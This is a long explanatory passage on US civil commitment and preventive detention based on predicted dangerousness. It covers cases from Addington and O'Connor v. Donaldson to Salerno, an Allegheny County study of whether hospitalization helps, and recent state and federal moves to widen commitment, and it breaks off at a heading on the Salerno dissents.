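# Civil commitment and preventive detention based on predicted dangerousness

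## What does it mean to confine someone for what they may do?

Preventive detention is confinement on the stated ground that a person is likely to do harm, whereas a prison sentence punishes harm already done. Andre Brigham Young, a Washington State man with six rape convictions over three decades, experienced both. One day before his last prison term was due to end in October 1990, the state asked a court to commit him as a "sexually violent predator" (SVP), as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Seling v. Young* (2001). The reason for confining him was now a forecast rather than a proven crime. The state's expert told a jury that further sexual violence was more likely than not, while Young's experts said that nobody can predict accurately who will reoffend. The jury agreed with the state, and Young was confined with no end date. He was released at 69, after nearly 20 years, according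 to The Spokesman-Review's *Center releases sex predator*; state experts had by then judged him unlikely to offend again.

Young's second confinement was a civil commitment, which is court-ordered confinement under civil law, usually in a hospital or treatment facility, without a criminal sentence. Civil commitment and preventive detention overlap but are not the same. A defendant whom a judge jails before trial as a danger to others is in preventive detention but not under civil commitment. A hospital patient who cannot manage food or shelter may be under civil commitment even though no one fears an attack.

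In this field, dangerousness is a legal finding that a person is likely enough to cause serious enough harm. Statutes differ on how likely and how serious the harm must be, so a person can be dangerous under one law and not under another. American courts also distinguish regulatory confinement, which protects the public, from punitive confinement. Much of the case law depends on whether a given scheme is regulatory or punitive.

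### Two powers of the state

A government needs a source of authority to lock up someone without a conviction. Chief Justice Warren Burger (1979) named two in *Addington v. Texas*. A state may use its police power to protect the community from people whose mental illness makes them dangerous, and its *parens patriae* power (Latin for "parent of the country") to care for people whose disorders leave them unable to care for themselves.

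Addington v. Texas shows how easily a state's power to care for a person can be confused with its power to protect others from him. Frank Addington had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals for years when police arrested him, in December 1975, on a misdemeanor charge of threatening his mother with assault. She petitioned for his indefinite commitment. Addington conceded that he was mentally ill and disputed only that he was dangerous. The judge asked the jury whether he needed hospitalization "for his own welfare and protection or the protection of others". The jury's yes could rest on either ground, so the verdict doesn't show which power Texas was using.

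The state's power to care for people and its power to protect the public justify different things. When the purpose is care, a mistaken release harms the patient as well as the public, which is a reason to make confinement easier. That reason does not apply to jailing a defendant before trial, because the purpose is not to provide the defendant with care. Sexually violent predator (SVP) laws are harder to classify because their main purpose is protection, but Washington's act also gives the confined person a right to adequate care and individualized treatment.

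### How sure a court must be

A standard of proof is how confident a judge or jury must be before deciding a disputed point. American law has three main standards. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the plaintiff needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not, and the two sides share the risk of a wrong result about equally. In a criminal trial, the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which puts almost all of that risk on the state. The third standard, clear and convincing evidence, lies between these two, and courts had used it for allegations of fraud and in deportation cases before Addington's appeal.

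Addington argued that the state should have to meet the criminal standard of proof, while the Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough. Chief Justice Burger, writing for a Court without dissent, chose the intermediate standard of clear and convincing evidence. He reasoned that a person who stands to lose his liberty should not bear half the risk of error. But he did not require the criminal standard, because commitment is not punishment, doctors and relatives continue to watch the patient and can correct a mistake, and a seriously ill person left untreated is not simply better off free. He also doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous, given how uncertain psychiatric diagnosis is.

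The difficulty of establishing danger could also be a reason for states to confine fewer people, rather than a reason to make their case easier to prove. Burger answered that a stricter standard would keep many patients from care they badly needed. This is an argument from *parens patriae*, and it is weaker where the state offers little care. He acknowledged that no direct studies existed of how jurors understand the three standards of proof. The ruling set a minimum, and states remained free to require stronger proof.

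The standard of proof is a matter of procedure. Addington also argued that the Texas criteria for commitment violated substantive due process, the constitutional rule that the government may not take away some kinds of liberty at all, however fair the hearing. Under this rule, a law that allowed the state to lock up people for being eccentric would be unconstitutional even if the trial were flawless. A challenge to preventive detention can therefore attack either how the state proved its case or the grounds on which the law allows confinement.

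### What a forecast can and cannot establish

The standard of proof also leaves open how great the danger must be. Washington had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt, the same standard as in a murder trial, that Young was a sexually violent predator, but the danger it had to prove was only a likelihood that he would offend again. A jury can be quite certain that a man belongs to a group in which most will offend again, and he may still be one of those who would not.

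The base rate is the share of a population that goes on to do the predicted act within a stated period. A false positive is a person predicted to do harm who would not have done it. *Mass Incarceration* (Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner, 2026), a yearly count by the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against imprisonment on the present scale, reports that 33 percent of people who had been in prison for a violent offense are arrested for another one within five years of release. If a state kept 100 such people locked up because of their record alone, about 67 of them would be false positives by this measure. The true number could be higher or lower, because some people are arrested for things they did not do and some violence never leads to an arrest.

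A test that sorts people within the group will do better, but how much better depends heavily on the base rate. For example, a test might correctly flag 80 percent of those who will offend and correctly clear 80 percent of those who will not. If it is applied to 1,000 people with a base rate of 33 percent, it flags 264 of the 330 future offenders and wrongly flags 134 of the other 670, so about a third of the people it flags are false positives. With a base rate of 5 percent, the same test flags 40 of the 50 future offenders and wrongly flags 190 of the other 950. More than four in five of the people flagged would not have offended, because the equally accurate test is now applied to fewer future offenders and more harmless people. Detention also makes these errors hard to detect, since a detained person has little chance to show that the forecast was false.

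### The three main forms in the United States

Three bodies of law govern most confinement based on predicted dangerousness. The pretrial column below follows the federal Bail Reform Act of 1984, which the Supreme Court upheld in *United States v. Salerno* (1987); state rules vary. In that column, probable cause means reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime, the same threshold police need for an arrest.

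| | Commitment for mental illness | Detention before trial | SVP commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is held | People with a serious mental illness | Defendants awaiting trial | People with a "mental abnormality" or personality disorder, usually near the end of a sentence |
| Past conduct required | None | Probable cause to believe in a crime | A charge or conviction for a sexual offense |
| What must be predicted | Harm to self or others, or in many states inability to meet basic needs | Danger to others that no release condition would control | Further sexual violence |
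| Standard of proof | At least clear and convincing evidence | Clear and convincing evidence | Beyond a reasonable doubt in most of these states as of 1998; clear and convincing evidence in the rest |
| Time limit | Typically a 72-hour emergency hold, then renewable court orders | Until the trial ends, with speedy-trial rules limiting the wait | Usually none |
| Who reviews the case | A judge, usually at each renewal | A judge, then an appeals court | A court, typically every year |

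Only the first form requires no alleged or proven offense. It requires an illness instead, and courts generally review the case sooner than under the other forms. Widra (2026), in *Involuntary commitment*, another Prison Policy Initiative study, found that 44 states and the District of Columbia require a new court order before a hospital can extend a psychiatric commitment.

The SVP column lists "charge or conviction" because commitment does not always require a conviction. Under the Kansas law at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), those who could qualify on a charge were mainly defendants too ill to stand trial, and the law also covered people acquitted by reason of insanity. Illinois goes further under a separate statute, the Sexually Dangerous Persons Act, which lets prosecutors seek commitment in place of a conviction. Miller (2026), in *Illinois ‘civil commitment’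 process can mean decades in custody without a conviction*, relays the account of James Howe, who spent nine years in an Illinois prison under that act without a guilty verdict. About 170 men were in a similar position in April 2026.

Yearly review does not limit confinement to a year. In *Hendricks* the justices counted in the Kansas law's favor that a single court proceeding could authorize no more than a year of confinement. Washington's law has also provided for annual examinations, and residents of its commitment center can ask a court for release at any time, as the Washington State Department of Social and Health Services explains in *Special Commitment Center*. Young was still held there for nearly two decades.

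### From the "furiously mad" to the sexual predator

People in the United States have been confined because they were considered dangerous since around the country's founding. A New York law of February 1788 allowed the detention of the "furiously mad", and the U.S. Supreme Court has cited it as evidence that civil confinement of some dangerous people fits American ideas of liberty. Such laws dealt with people whose disorder was obvious.

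In the 1930s legislatures began to pass commitment laws for a different group, serious sex offenders. Michigan was first, and by 1939 three states had such laws, which most often called these offenders "sexual psychopaths". Lieb and Matson (1998), in *Sexual Predator Commitment Laws in the United States*, a survey for Washington's state policy institute, sum up the reasoning as "mad, not bad": such people needed treatment, and once cured they could safely go home. Commitment replaced a prison sentence and could follow a first offense. By the late 1960s more than half the states had such a law.

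States with sexual psychopath laws did not always use them much. Minnesota committed only 221 people in the first 30 years of its 1939 statute. Support for the laws then fell, partly because graduates of the treatment programs had committed horrific crimes and partly because appeals courts found that parts of the laws infringed civil liberties. Voters and legislators also wanted long prison terms. In Washington, only about 20 percent of those who entered the program completed it successfully, and courts could send those who failed back for an ordinary criminal sentence. By the 1990s, only 13 states and the District of Columbia still had sexual psychopath laws.

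Washington's Community Protection Act of 1990 allowed commitment after a prison term, rather than in place of one as before, and mainly targeted repeat offenders. The legislature described a "small but extremely dangerous group" who did not have the kind of mental disease that would qualify them for ordinary commitment. The act covered them with the term "mental abnormality", a category that is defined by legislatures, not doctors, and is broader than psychiatric illness.

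New Jersey's experience shows why lawmakers wanted the wider category. In 1994 the state tried to avoid constitutional trouble by adapting its general commitment law to sex offenders. By 1998, Lieb and Matson report, about a third of the people committed that way had been released because courts reviewing their cases did not find enough danger arising from mental disorder. Those released were typically pedophiles with no psychosis and no outward sign of threat. New Jersey then passed a statute on the Washington model. By the summer of 1998, 12 states had such laws, and more than 520 people had been committed under them. *Civil Commitment of People Convicted of Sex Offenses in the United States* (Hoppe, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that 20 states, the federal government and the District of Columbia had such laws by October 2020.

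### How many people each form holds

No agency counts all three groups, and the available figures measure different things. For psychiatric commitment, there is only a rough estimate of the number per year. Widra, extrapolating from partial state records, puts it at hundreds of thousands of forced hospitalizations. Most are short, if California is typical. In 2023, that state had about 81,000 detentions of up to 72 hours and 42,000 initial 14-day hospitalizations, but only about 4,000 30-day extensions and 38 180-day extensions.

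Pretrial numbers are firmer, though they cover a broader group. *Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng, 2026), the official federal count, reports 450,700 unconvicted people in local jails at midyear 2024, or 68 percent of the jail population. Sawyer and colleagues, who also include federal detainees and young people in youth facilities, arrived at 465,000 in March 2026. Both figures include many people who are in jail because they cannot pay bail, and others held for reasons such as an alleged probation violation, so neither shows how many people a judge found dangerous.

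The SVP population is much smaller. Sawyer and colleagues estimate it at roughly 6,400 people, based on state figures that mostly date from 2024 to 2026, with the oldest from 2018. Their total excludes 18,948 patients whom criminal courts had sent to state psychiatric hospitals, as of a 2023 survey, for evaluation or treatment before trial, or after an insanity verdict. Advocates for people under SVP laws think the usual numbers are too low. Just Future's *How many are held under “sex offender civil commitment” laws?*, an undated page that disputes an older survey with the same total of 6,400, suggests saying "more than 7000" and says the true figure may be as high as 10,000. But that upper estimate includes people on conditional release, who live in the community under state control.

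## When may a person with a mental illness be confined as dangerous, and does it help?

Commitment law differs from state to state, but most psychiatric cases go through the same steps: an emergency hold, an examination, a court hearing, an order and, if the hospital wants more time, a renewal. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, keeps unusually complete records of these steps. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy 2025), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses those records to study 16,630 examinations between June 2014 and the end of 2023. All the patients were adults under 65 whom the county had not examined before.

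### From the first call to a court order

A case often begins when a relative calls a county hotline after seeing or hearing someone threaten harm. An official decides whether the account is serious enough to justify an examination, and approves 84 percent of calls. Police officers and doctors don't need this approval. The police then usually take the person to a hospital emergency department. Relatives started almost half of the cases in the study, and police officers started 22.5 percent.

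A doctor there, who need not be a psychiatrist, must examine the person within two hours. The doctor speaks to the person and to whoever made the report, and decides whether mental illness makes the person a danger at that moment. The county records four grounds: danger to others, attempted suicide, self-mutilation and inability to care for oneself. The hospital can hold the person for up to five days on this one doctor's judgment, but 72 hours is a common limit elsewhere.

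To keep someone longer, the hospital must ask a court, which usually holds a hearing about three days after the examination. The court can extend the stay to about 20 days, and later orders can add 90 or 180 days. Of every 100 people examined, doctors held 78. Hospitals asked to keep 39 of them past the fifth day, and the court agreed for 29. Hospitals sought a 90-day order for six and a 180-day order for fewer than one. For about half of the people held, no court considered whether the evidence of danger was clear and convincing.

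Widra found that other states cap a single court order at anywhere from 14 days to a year, and courts can renew the orders indefinitely. A person under an order may wait in an emergency room or a private hospital until a state hospital has a bed. Some patients leave early on provisional discharge, meaning they must meet conditions, such as outpatient treatment, while the commitment order remains in force. A patient who breaks the conditions can be sent back to the hospital.

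### What the Constitution requires

Until the 1970s, many states could commit people simply because they were mentally ill and needed treatment. Florida committed Kenneth Donaldson in January 1957, at his father's request, and its state hospital at Chattahoochee kept him for almost 15 years. He had never harmed anyone or been suicidal. A halfway house and an old college friend both offered to take him in, but the hospital's superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, refused to release him. The hospital gave Donaldson little treatment. He found a responsible job in a hotel soon after his release. He sued O'Connor for damages.

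Donaldson's case reached the Supreme Court as *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975). Justice Potter Stewart, writing for all nine justices, held that a state may not confine, "without more", a person who is not dangerous and can live safely in freedom, alone or with the help of willing family or friends. A diagnosis of mental illness is therefore not enough to justify confinement, and a commitment that was lawful when it began cannot continue after the reason for it has gone.

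In *O'Connor*, Stewart did not decide whether a state could confine a harmless person in order to treat him, because Donaldson had received only custody. The ruling is therefore narrower than lawyers and psychiatrists often suggest when they summarize it as a rule that only dangerous people may be committed. It also protects only people who can "live safely" in freedom, which excludes those who cannot find food or shelter. Most states may commit these people as "gravely disabled" even if they threaten nobody, and much of the recent expansion of commitment has involved this group.

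*Addington v. Texas* (1979) required states to justify commitment by at least clear and convincing evidence, which was less than some lower courts had demanded. In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), a federal court had required Wisconsin to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. Chief Justice Burger rejected that standard because a criminal jury mostly decides whether certain events took place, while a commitment hearing depends on how psychiatrists interpret the events. He also rejected the ordinary civil standard as too risky for the patient. The Texas jury had been told to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, but Burger let states drop "unequivocal" because it came close to the criminal standard.

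*Clear but Unconvincing*, a law review article, argues that the Court should have chosen the criminal standard because the weaker one harms patients' health and undermines public safety. Burger, by contrast, had assumed that a stricter standard would keep very ill people from care they needed. Which view is right depends on what happens to the people a stricter standard would release.

### Held for longer than the sentence

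The rules are looser for someone found not guilty by reason of insanity. Police arrested Michael Jones in September 1975 for trying to steal a jacket from a department store in Washington, D.C., a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year. The court accepted his insanity plea and sent him to a psychiatric hospital. After more than a year there, Jones argued that the government should either release him or commit him through the ordinary civil process, which requires clear and convincing evidence that a person is ill and dangerous.

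The Supreme Court rejected his argument by five votes to four in *Jones v. United States* (1983). Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that the verdict had already established that Jones had committed a crime and had done so because of mental illness. The government could therefore infer that he was still ill and dangerous, and require him to prove otherwise. Powell also held that the maximum sentence was irrelevant, because sentences are set as punishment and an acquitted person is not being punished. The hospital could keep Jones until he had recovered or was no longer dangerous.

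The weak point in Powell's reasoning is the inference that someone who tried to steal a jacket is dangerous. Powell defended it on the grounds that a thief may turn violent when trying to escape, and that any criminal act shows some danger to the public. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, objected that an attempted theft is little evidence of whether a person will be violent years later. Under Powell's reasoning, a shoplifter who pleads insanity can be confined far longer than one who pleads guilty. The Court set a limit in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), when it barred a state from holding a person acquitted by reason of insanity who was no longer mentally ill.

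Widra estimates that about 7,900 people are in hospitals on any given day after a verdict of insanity or "guilty but mentally ill". A "guilty but mentally ill" verdict is a conviction, and the person must still serve the sentence. Most insanity verdicts result from plea bargains rather than contested trials, so many defendants accept confinement with no fixed end as part of a deal.

### A natural experiment in Pittsburgh

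None of these rulings required a state to show that commitment makes anyone safer. Its effect is hard to measure because doctors try to hospitalize the people at greatest risk, who may do worse than those released even if hospitalization helps them. A simple comparison in Allegheny County shows no significant difference in later violence or death between people who were hospitalized and people who were released. That could mean that hospitalization does nothing, or that it helps some patients and harms others.

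A researcher could solve this problem by choosing at random who goes to the hospital, but an ethics board would be unlikely to allow that. Emanuel and colleagues found something close to random assignment in the way emergency departments assign work. A doctor who finishes one case takes the most urgent case on the waiting list, so the patient's doctor depends largely on who is free. Doctors near the lenient end of the range hospitalized 64 percent of their patients, while those near the strict end hospitalized 93 percent. Two similar patients who arrive during the same kind of shift can therefore face quite different odds of confinement.

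The researchers measured how strict each doctor was from the doctor's decisions about other patients, and compared only patients who had come to the same hospital at similar times. They left out children, older people and repeat patients, because hospitals sometimes steer those cases to particular doctors. They also checked that patients were assigned to doctors effectively at random. Characteristics such as age, education and past criminal charges helped predict whether patients would be hospitalized, but not how strict their doctor would be.

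Being assigned to a doctor who hospitalizes everyone, rather than one who hospitalizes no one, would raise a patient's chance of hospitalization by about 83 percentage points (not 100, because a doctor's other decisions don't perfectly predict the next one). It would also raise the patient's chance of facing a violent-crime charge within three months by 2.1 points. If the choice of doctor matters only because it changes who is hospitalized, the whole increase must come from the patients whose treatment changed. Dividing 2.1 by 0.83 gives the effect of hospitalization on those patients, about 2.5 points, or 2.6 with the unrounded figures. The same method gives an increase of 1.0 point in deaths by suicide or overdose.

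| Outcome within three months of the examination | If released | If hospitalized |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Among 1,000 such patients, hospitalization would mean about 26 more people charged with violent crimes and 10 more deaths. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors compatible with about 4 to 48 more people charged and 2 to 18 more deaths. But both ranges are above zero, so the results don't support the idea that hospitalization made these patients safer.

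"These patients" are only those whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would not, roughly 43 percent of those examined. Any doctor would probably hospitalize someone in severe psychosis who has just attacked a relative, so comparing doctors cannot show how hospitalization affects such people. It may well save their lives. Widra omits this limit when she cites the study as evidence that forced hospitalization in general doubles the risk of death and criminal charges.

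The limit also matters for other counties. Doctors in Allegheny County hospitalized a high share of the people they examined, perhaps partly because a man with a history of commitment had shot two people dead at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012. Where doctors admit fewer people, the borderline patients are likely to be sicker and could benefit more. But borderline cases matter most to a government deciding whether to confine slightly more or fewer people.

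Emanuel and colleagues found that hospitalization disrupted people's lives, which may explain the harm. It cut earnings by about $1,100 in the following quarter, mostly among people whose stay the court had extended. It also raised shelter use by 1.5 percentage points in the first month among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the past year, though that estimate is less certain. They found no increase in outpatient care afterward and no improvement in how regularly patients filled antipsychotic prescriptions. They found little evidence that patients lost their tolerance for drugs in the hospital and then overdosed.

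In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, the writer Freddie deBoer challenges the two assumptions on which the study's design depends. He doubts that chance decides which doctor a patient sees, and that the doctor affects the patient only through the decision to hospitalize. The first objection is weaker, because the researchers checked that assumption against the characteristics they observed and it held up. Nobody can fully test the second assumption. Different doctors run the inpatient wards, which makes it more plausible, but a lenient emergency doctor might also be better at calming people or finding them help outside the hospital. The estimated benefit of release would then include some of the benefit of seeing a better doctor.

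Criminal charges, like arrests, are an imperfect measure of violence. But people have less opportunity to commit crimes in a locked ward, which would tend to make hospitalization look better than it is. The findings on suicide also fit with a 2022 study, cited by Emanuel and colleagues, that found no clear evidence that hospitalization reduced suicide risk among Californians who went to emergency departments after harming themselves. Still, even good results from one county are weak grounds for national policy.

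### Making commitment easier

Some states had begun to commit more people before the recent changes in the law. *Involuntary Inpatient Civil Commitment* (2025), which gathered figures from 32 states and the District of Columbia, reports that commitment rates rose significantly between 2010 and 2022 in nine states and the District. Rates stayed about level in the other 23 states. The records are poor, however, and state mental health agencies reported much higher rates than courts did.

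Emergency holds are more common than court orders and vary even more between states. The usual national estimate of about 1.2 million involuntary hospitalizations a year comes from a 2021 study by Lee and Cohen, which also found 29 emergency detentions per 100,000 people in Connecticut and 966 in Florida. Differences in law, police practice and record-keeping must account for most of that gap, since mental illness is very unlikely to be 33 times as common in Florida.

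New York and California have since widened their criteria, as *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) describes in a psychiatric law journal. In 2022, New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, directed police and outreach workers to take people to a hospital for examination if they seemed mentally ill and unable to meet their basic needs, even if they had done nothing dangerous recently. In 2025, New York State amended its law to clarify that a "substantial risk of harm" can include being unable to get food, shelter or medical care. In 2023, California passed Senate Bill 43, which extended its criteria to people who cannot keep themselves safe or get necessary medical care. The bill also allowed commitment for a severe substance use disorder without any other mental illness. Oregon has also lowered its threshold, according to *Executive Order 14321 at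 One Year*, a guide for hospitals from the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

Politicians often defend these laws as protection against violence. Kathy Hochul, New York's governor, cited attacks on the subway when she announced the 2025 amendments. But the amendments mainly extend the state's power to commit people who cannot look after themselves. States could already commit people who were likely to attack others.

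President Donald Trump made the same connection in Executive Order 14321, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (2025). The order, signed on July 24, 2025, said that moving homeless people into long-term institutions through civil commitment "will restore public order". It told the attorney general to seek the reversal of court rulings that hinder such commitments and to help states adopt "maximally flexible" commitment standards. It also told federal agencies to look for ways to give preference in grants to states and cities that commit people who are dangerous or cannot care for themselves.

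A president cannot change state commitment law or overrule *O'Connor*. Epstein Becker Green reported that a year after the order, the federal government had not gone to court to overturn the main precedents. The order's influence came mostly through funding, as agencies began writing its priorities into the terms of housing and homelessness grants worth billions of dollars.

The Justice Department has also reduced federal pressure on states to treat people outside institutions. That pressure was based on *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), a case about two women whom Georgia had kept in a psychiatric hospital after their clinicians judged that they could live in the community. The Supreme Court held that unjustified isolation in an institution is discrimination under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Federal regulations go further and require states to serve disabled people in the most integrated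 setting that suits their needs. The department used the ruling and those regulations to obtain agreements or court orders in nearly a dozen states.

In June 2026 the department's lawyers concluded in *Application of the Rehabilitation Act and Americans with Disabilities Act* (2026) that neither law creates such a requirement or lets agencies impose one. A month later the department announced in a Federal Register notice, *Clarification on Department of Justice Guidance* (2026), that its 2011 guidance on *Olmstead* was unenforceable and that it would no longer rely on it. The Arc, a disability group, calls this a serious retreat in *DOJ Actions on Olmstead Threaten the Right of People With Disabilities* (2026), but also points out that the notice doesn't overturn *Olmstead* or the regulations. The notice also doesn't change what a state must prove to commit someone, but it makes the federal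 government less likely to sue a state for keeping people in institutions when they could live outside them.

### Should states commit more people?

The case for confinement starts with the closing of the state hospitals. Between 1970 and 2018, states eliminated 84 percent of their hospital beds, and the community clinics meant to replace them never had enough money. Justice Anthony Kennedy warned in *Olmstead* that fear of lawsuits could drive people out of proper care and into places with too little help. The Department of Justice now says he was right, noting that chronic homelessness rose by more than 70 percent between 2018 and 2024.

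Some people living on the street are too ill to look after themselves, and an illness can itself be the reason a person refuses treatment. Leaving such a person alone out of respect for their autonomy can amount to neglect. But the department's own figures do not support commitment as a general answer to homelessness. In 2024, 22 percent of homeless people had a serious mental illness, and not all of them would meet even the wider criteria. The 67 percent the department cites for any mental health disorder includes many conditions for which no court would commit anyone.

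Hospital administrators told Emanuel and colleagues that exhausted relatives who had run out of alternatives often pressed doctors to admit someone. Their fear is reasonable, because one in five people examined in Allegheny County died within five years, a higher rate than among people leaving jail or entering homeless shelters. Yet relatives had started about 63 percent of the cases on which doctors would disagree, and in those cases hospitalization appeared to do harm. These families needed help, but a few days in a locked ward may have been the wrong kind of help.

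Some states have a less drastic option than confinement: a court orders treatment, but the person lives at home. California reported that participants in 27 counties had 52 percent fewer hospitalizations and 41 percent fewer contacts with the police. However, people tend to enter such programs when their illness is at its worst, and many would have improved anyway. Randomized trials, which account for that improvement, have found no significant advantage over ordinary support services after a hospital stay, according to Widra.

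Opponents of expansion also object on principle. Jennifer Mathis of the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law, a disability rights group, told Michigan Public (2026) that courts and Congress made institutions a last resort because people's liberty is at stake. Wider criteria may also affect racial groups unequally. Black residents make up 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's population but about 27 percent of the people examined in the study.

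The evidence for committing people with addictions is weaker still. Massachusetts orders more than 6,000 people a year into addiction treatment. More than a third of those released reported relapsing the same day, and fewer than one in ten attended their follow-up appointments. In 2019, three-quarters of the men it forced into treatment were held in a jail or prison, although they had no criminal charge or conviction. The American Psychiatric Association neither endorses nor opposes commitment for addiction, because nobody has yet shown that it works.

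Many critics think the main problem is a shortage of treatment rather than of legal power. California's state auditor examined the commitment law in three counties in 2020 and found no evidence that the criteria were too narrow. The auditor did find that people under commitment waited an average of 345 days for a state hospital bed without adequate care, which Burger had expected commitment to provide. The legislature still widened the criteria three years later. New York paired its amendments with money for beds and housing, though critics there doubt that it will be enough.

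## Why did the US Supreme Court let dangerous defendants be jailed before trial?

Psychiatric commitment requires mental illness as well as dangerousness. A defendant awaiting trial is usually sane, and no jury has yet convicted him. American judges could traditionally jail him to make sure he came to trial or to protect witnesses. In 1987 the Supreme Court decided that federal judges could also jail him to prevent crimes unrelated to his case.

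### From the risk of flight to the risk of crime

The Bail Reform Act of 1966 required federal judges to set the mildest conditions that would bring a defendant back to court. Except in capital cases, judges could not refuse bail on the grounds that a defendant was dangerous. But they could still keep a defendant in jail by setting bail higher than the person could pay.

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 allowed judges to detain defendants because they were dangerous. Prosecutors can ask for a detention hearing if the charge is a crime of violence, an offense punishable by death or life imprisonment, a serious drug offense, or a felony by someone with at least two earlier convictions for serious crimes. The judge must detain the defendant if "no condition or combination of conditions" would reasonably assure that he returns to court and that other people are safe. The government has to prove danger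 by clear and convincing evidence, the standard *Addington* had set for psychiatric patients.

*United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court case that tested the act, began with two arrests on March 21, 1986. Prosecutors described Anthony Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family, part of the New York Mafia, and Vincent Cafaro as one of its captains. The indictment had 29 counts and alleged 35 acts of racketeering, including fraud, extortion, illegal gambling and conspiracy to murder. At the detention hearing, prosecutors summarized wiretapped conversations and said two witnesses would tie Salerno personally to two murder plots. Salerno offered character witnesses and a doctor's letter about his health. Cafaro called no witnesses and dismissed the recordings as "tough talk".

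The trial judge detained both men, reasoning that a criminal organization keeps operating after its leaders are arrested, and that its ordinary business included beatings and murder. A divided Second Circuit appeals court reversed him. It accepted that judges could jail defendants who might flee or intimidate witnesses, because a court has to be able to hold the trial. But it held that substantive due process forbids the government to take away all of a person's liberty solely to prevent future crimes. In its view, criminal law holds people responsible for what they have done, not for what they might do. Every other federal appeals court that had considered the act had upheld it, so the Supreme Court took the case.

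### How the majority reasoned

The Supreme Court reversed the Second Circuit by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist began by noting that the defendants had brought a "facial" challenge. They argued that no court could ever use the act to detain anyone as dangerous, rather than that the judge had misapplied it to them. To win such a challenge, a person must show that the law would be invalid in every possible case. The government therefore needed only one kind of defendant whom it could lawfully detain, such as an alleged Mafia boss linked to two murder plots.

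Rehnquist then asked whether detention under the act was punishment, which the government may not impose before a conviction. He looked first at what the legislature intended. Unless Congress expressly set out to punish, confinement is regulatory if it is rationally connected to another purpose and not excessive for that purpose. The act's history showed that Congress wanted to prevent crimes by people on release, not to punish them in advance. Rehnquist also found that the detention was not excessive, because the act covered only serious charges, guaranteed a prompt hearing, and required jails to keep these defendants apart from convicted prisoners where practicable. The Speedy Trial Act also limited how long they could be held before trial.

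Detention can last longer than the Speedy Trial Act's time limit suggests. The Act generally calls for a trial within 70 days of the indictment or first court appearance, but those days don't include time the judge spends considering motions or delays the judge finds serve the interests of justice. Salerno's trial was due to begin in March 1987, a year after his arrest. In a footnote, Rehnquist declined to say when detention might last so long that it became punishment, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question.

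After deciding that the act was regulatory, the Court still had to decide whether due process allowed it. Salerno's lawyers argued that the Constitution put up a "wall" against detaining people for danger, which no government interest could overcome. Rehnquist answered with precedents. The Court had let the government detain enemy aliens in wartime, and had rejected the claim of a man whom a governor jailed without probable cause during an insurrection. It had also allowed the government to detain potentially dangerous aliens awaiting deportation, mentally ill people who were a danger to others, and dangerous defendants too ill to stand trial. Police could hold a suspect briefly after an arrest, and judges could hold a defendant who might flee.

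The closest precedent was *Schall v. Martin* (1984), in which the Court had upheld a New York law that let judges hold a juvenile arrested on any charge if he might commit another crime before his case was heard. The Second Circuit had declined to apply *Schall* to adults because juveniles have a weaker claim to liberty. Rehnquist replied that a victim suffers the same harm whatever the offender's age, and that Congress had been more careful than New York because its act covered only serious charges. But New York's law had stricter time limits, requiring a hearing on probable cause within three days and allowing no more than 14 days of detention after that. Solicitor General Charles Fried (1987), in the *Reply Brief for the United States*, could say only that the federal limits were "more flexible, but still restrictive".

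None of these precedents involved jailing a sane adult citizen in peacetime for crimes he might commit against the general public. Rehnquist conceded the "general rule" that the government may not detain people before a judgment of guilt, but argued that the rule already had enough exceptions for one more not to be "totally novel". This is a weak justification, because each new exception makes the next easier to defend. Fried's list of precedents had included *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the notorious ruling that upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, but Rehnquist left it out.

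Rehnquist found no absolute bar to detention before trial, so he weighed public safety against liberty. He called the government's interest in preventing crime by arrested people "compelling", and thought it strongest where there was probable cause to believe the defendant had committed a serious crime and convincing proof that the defendant was still a threat. He accepted that liberty is a fundamental right, but held that public safety can outweigh it when the government proves that a defendant poses "an identified and articulable threat to an individual or the community".

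The act's procedures were meant to make that finding accurate. A defendant can have a lawyer, testify, present evidence and cross-examine any witnesses who appear. The judge must consider factors listed in the act, such as the strength of the evidence and the defendant's history, and must explain a detention order in writing. The defendant can appeal at once. Several of these protections go beyond what New York gave juveniles. However, prosecutors may summarize their evidence instead of calling witnesses, as they mostly did with Salerno, which leaves the defense with fewer people to cross-examine. Rehnquist took for granted that judges can tell who is dangerous. He quoted *Schall* as saying that predicting crime is not "inherently unattainable", but gave no figures on how often such predictions are right. Eight years earlier, in *Addington*, the Court had declined to require the criminal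 standard of proof for civil commitment, partly because it doubted that a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone was mentally ill and likely to be dangerous.

The defendants' remaining argument relied on the Eighth Amendment, which says that "excessive bail shall not be required". They cited *Stack v. Boyle* (1951), in which the Court had said that bail is excessive if it is higher than needed to bring the defendant to trial. Rehnquist read *Stack* as a case about how much bail a court may set when preventing flight is the only goal. He pointed out that the amendment does not mention flight or say that bail must be available to everyone. He concluded that when Congress acts on another compelling interest, such as public safety, a court may refuse bail altogether. He did not decide whether the clause limits Congress as well as judges.

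### The dissents

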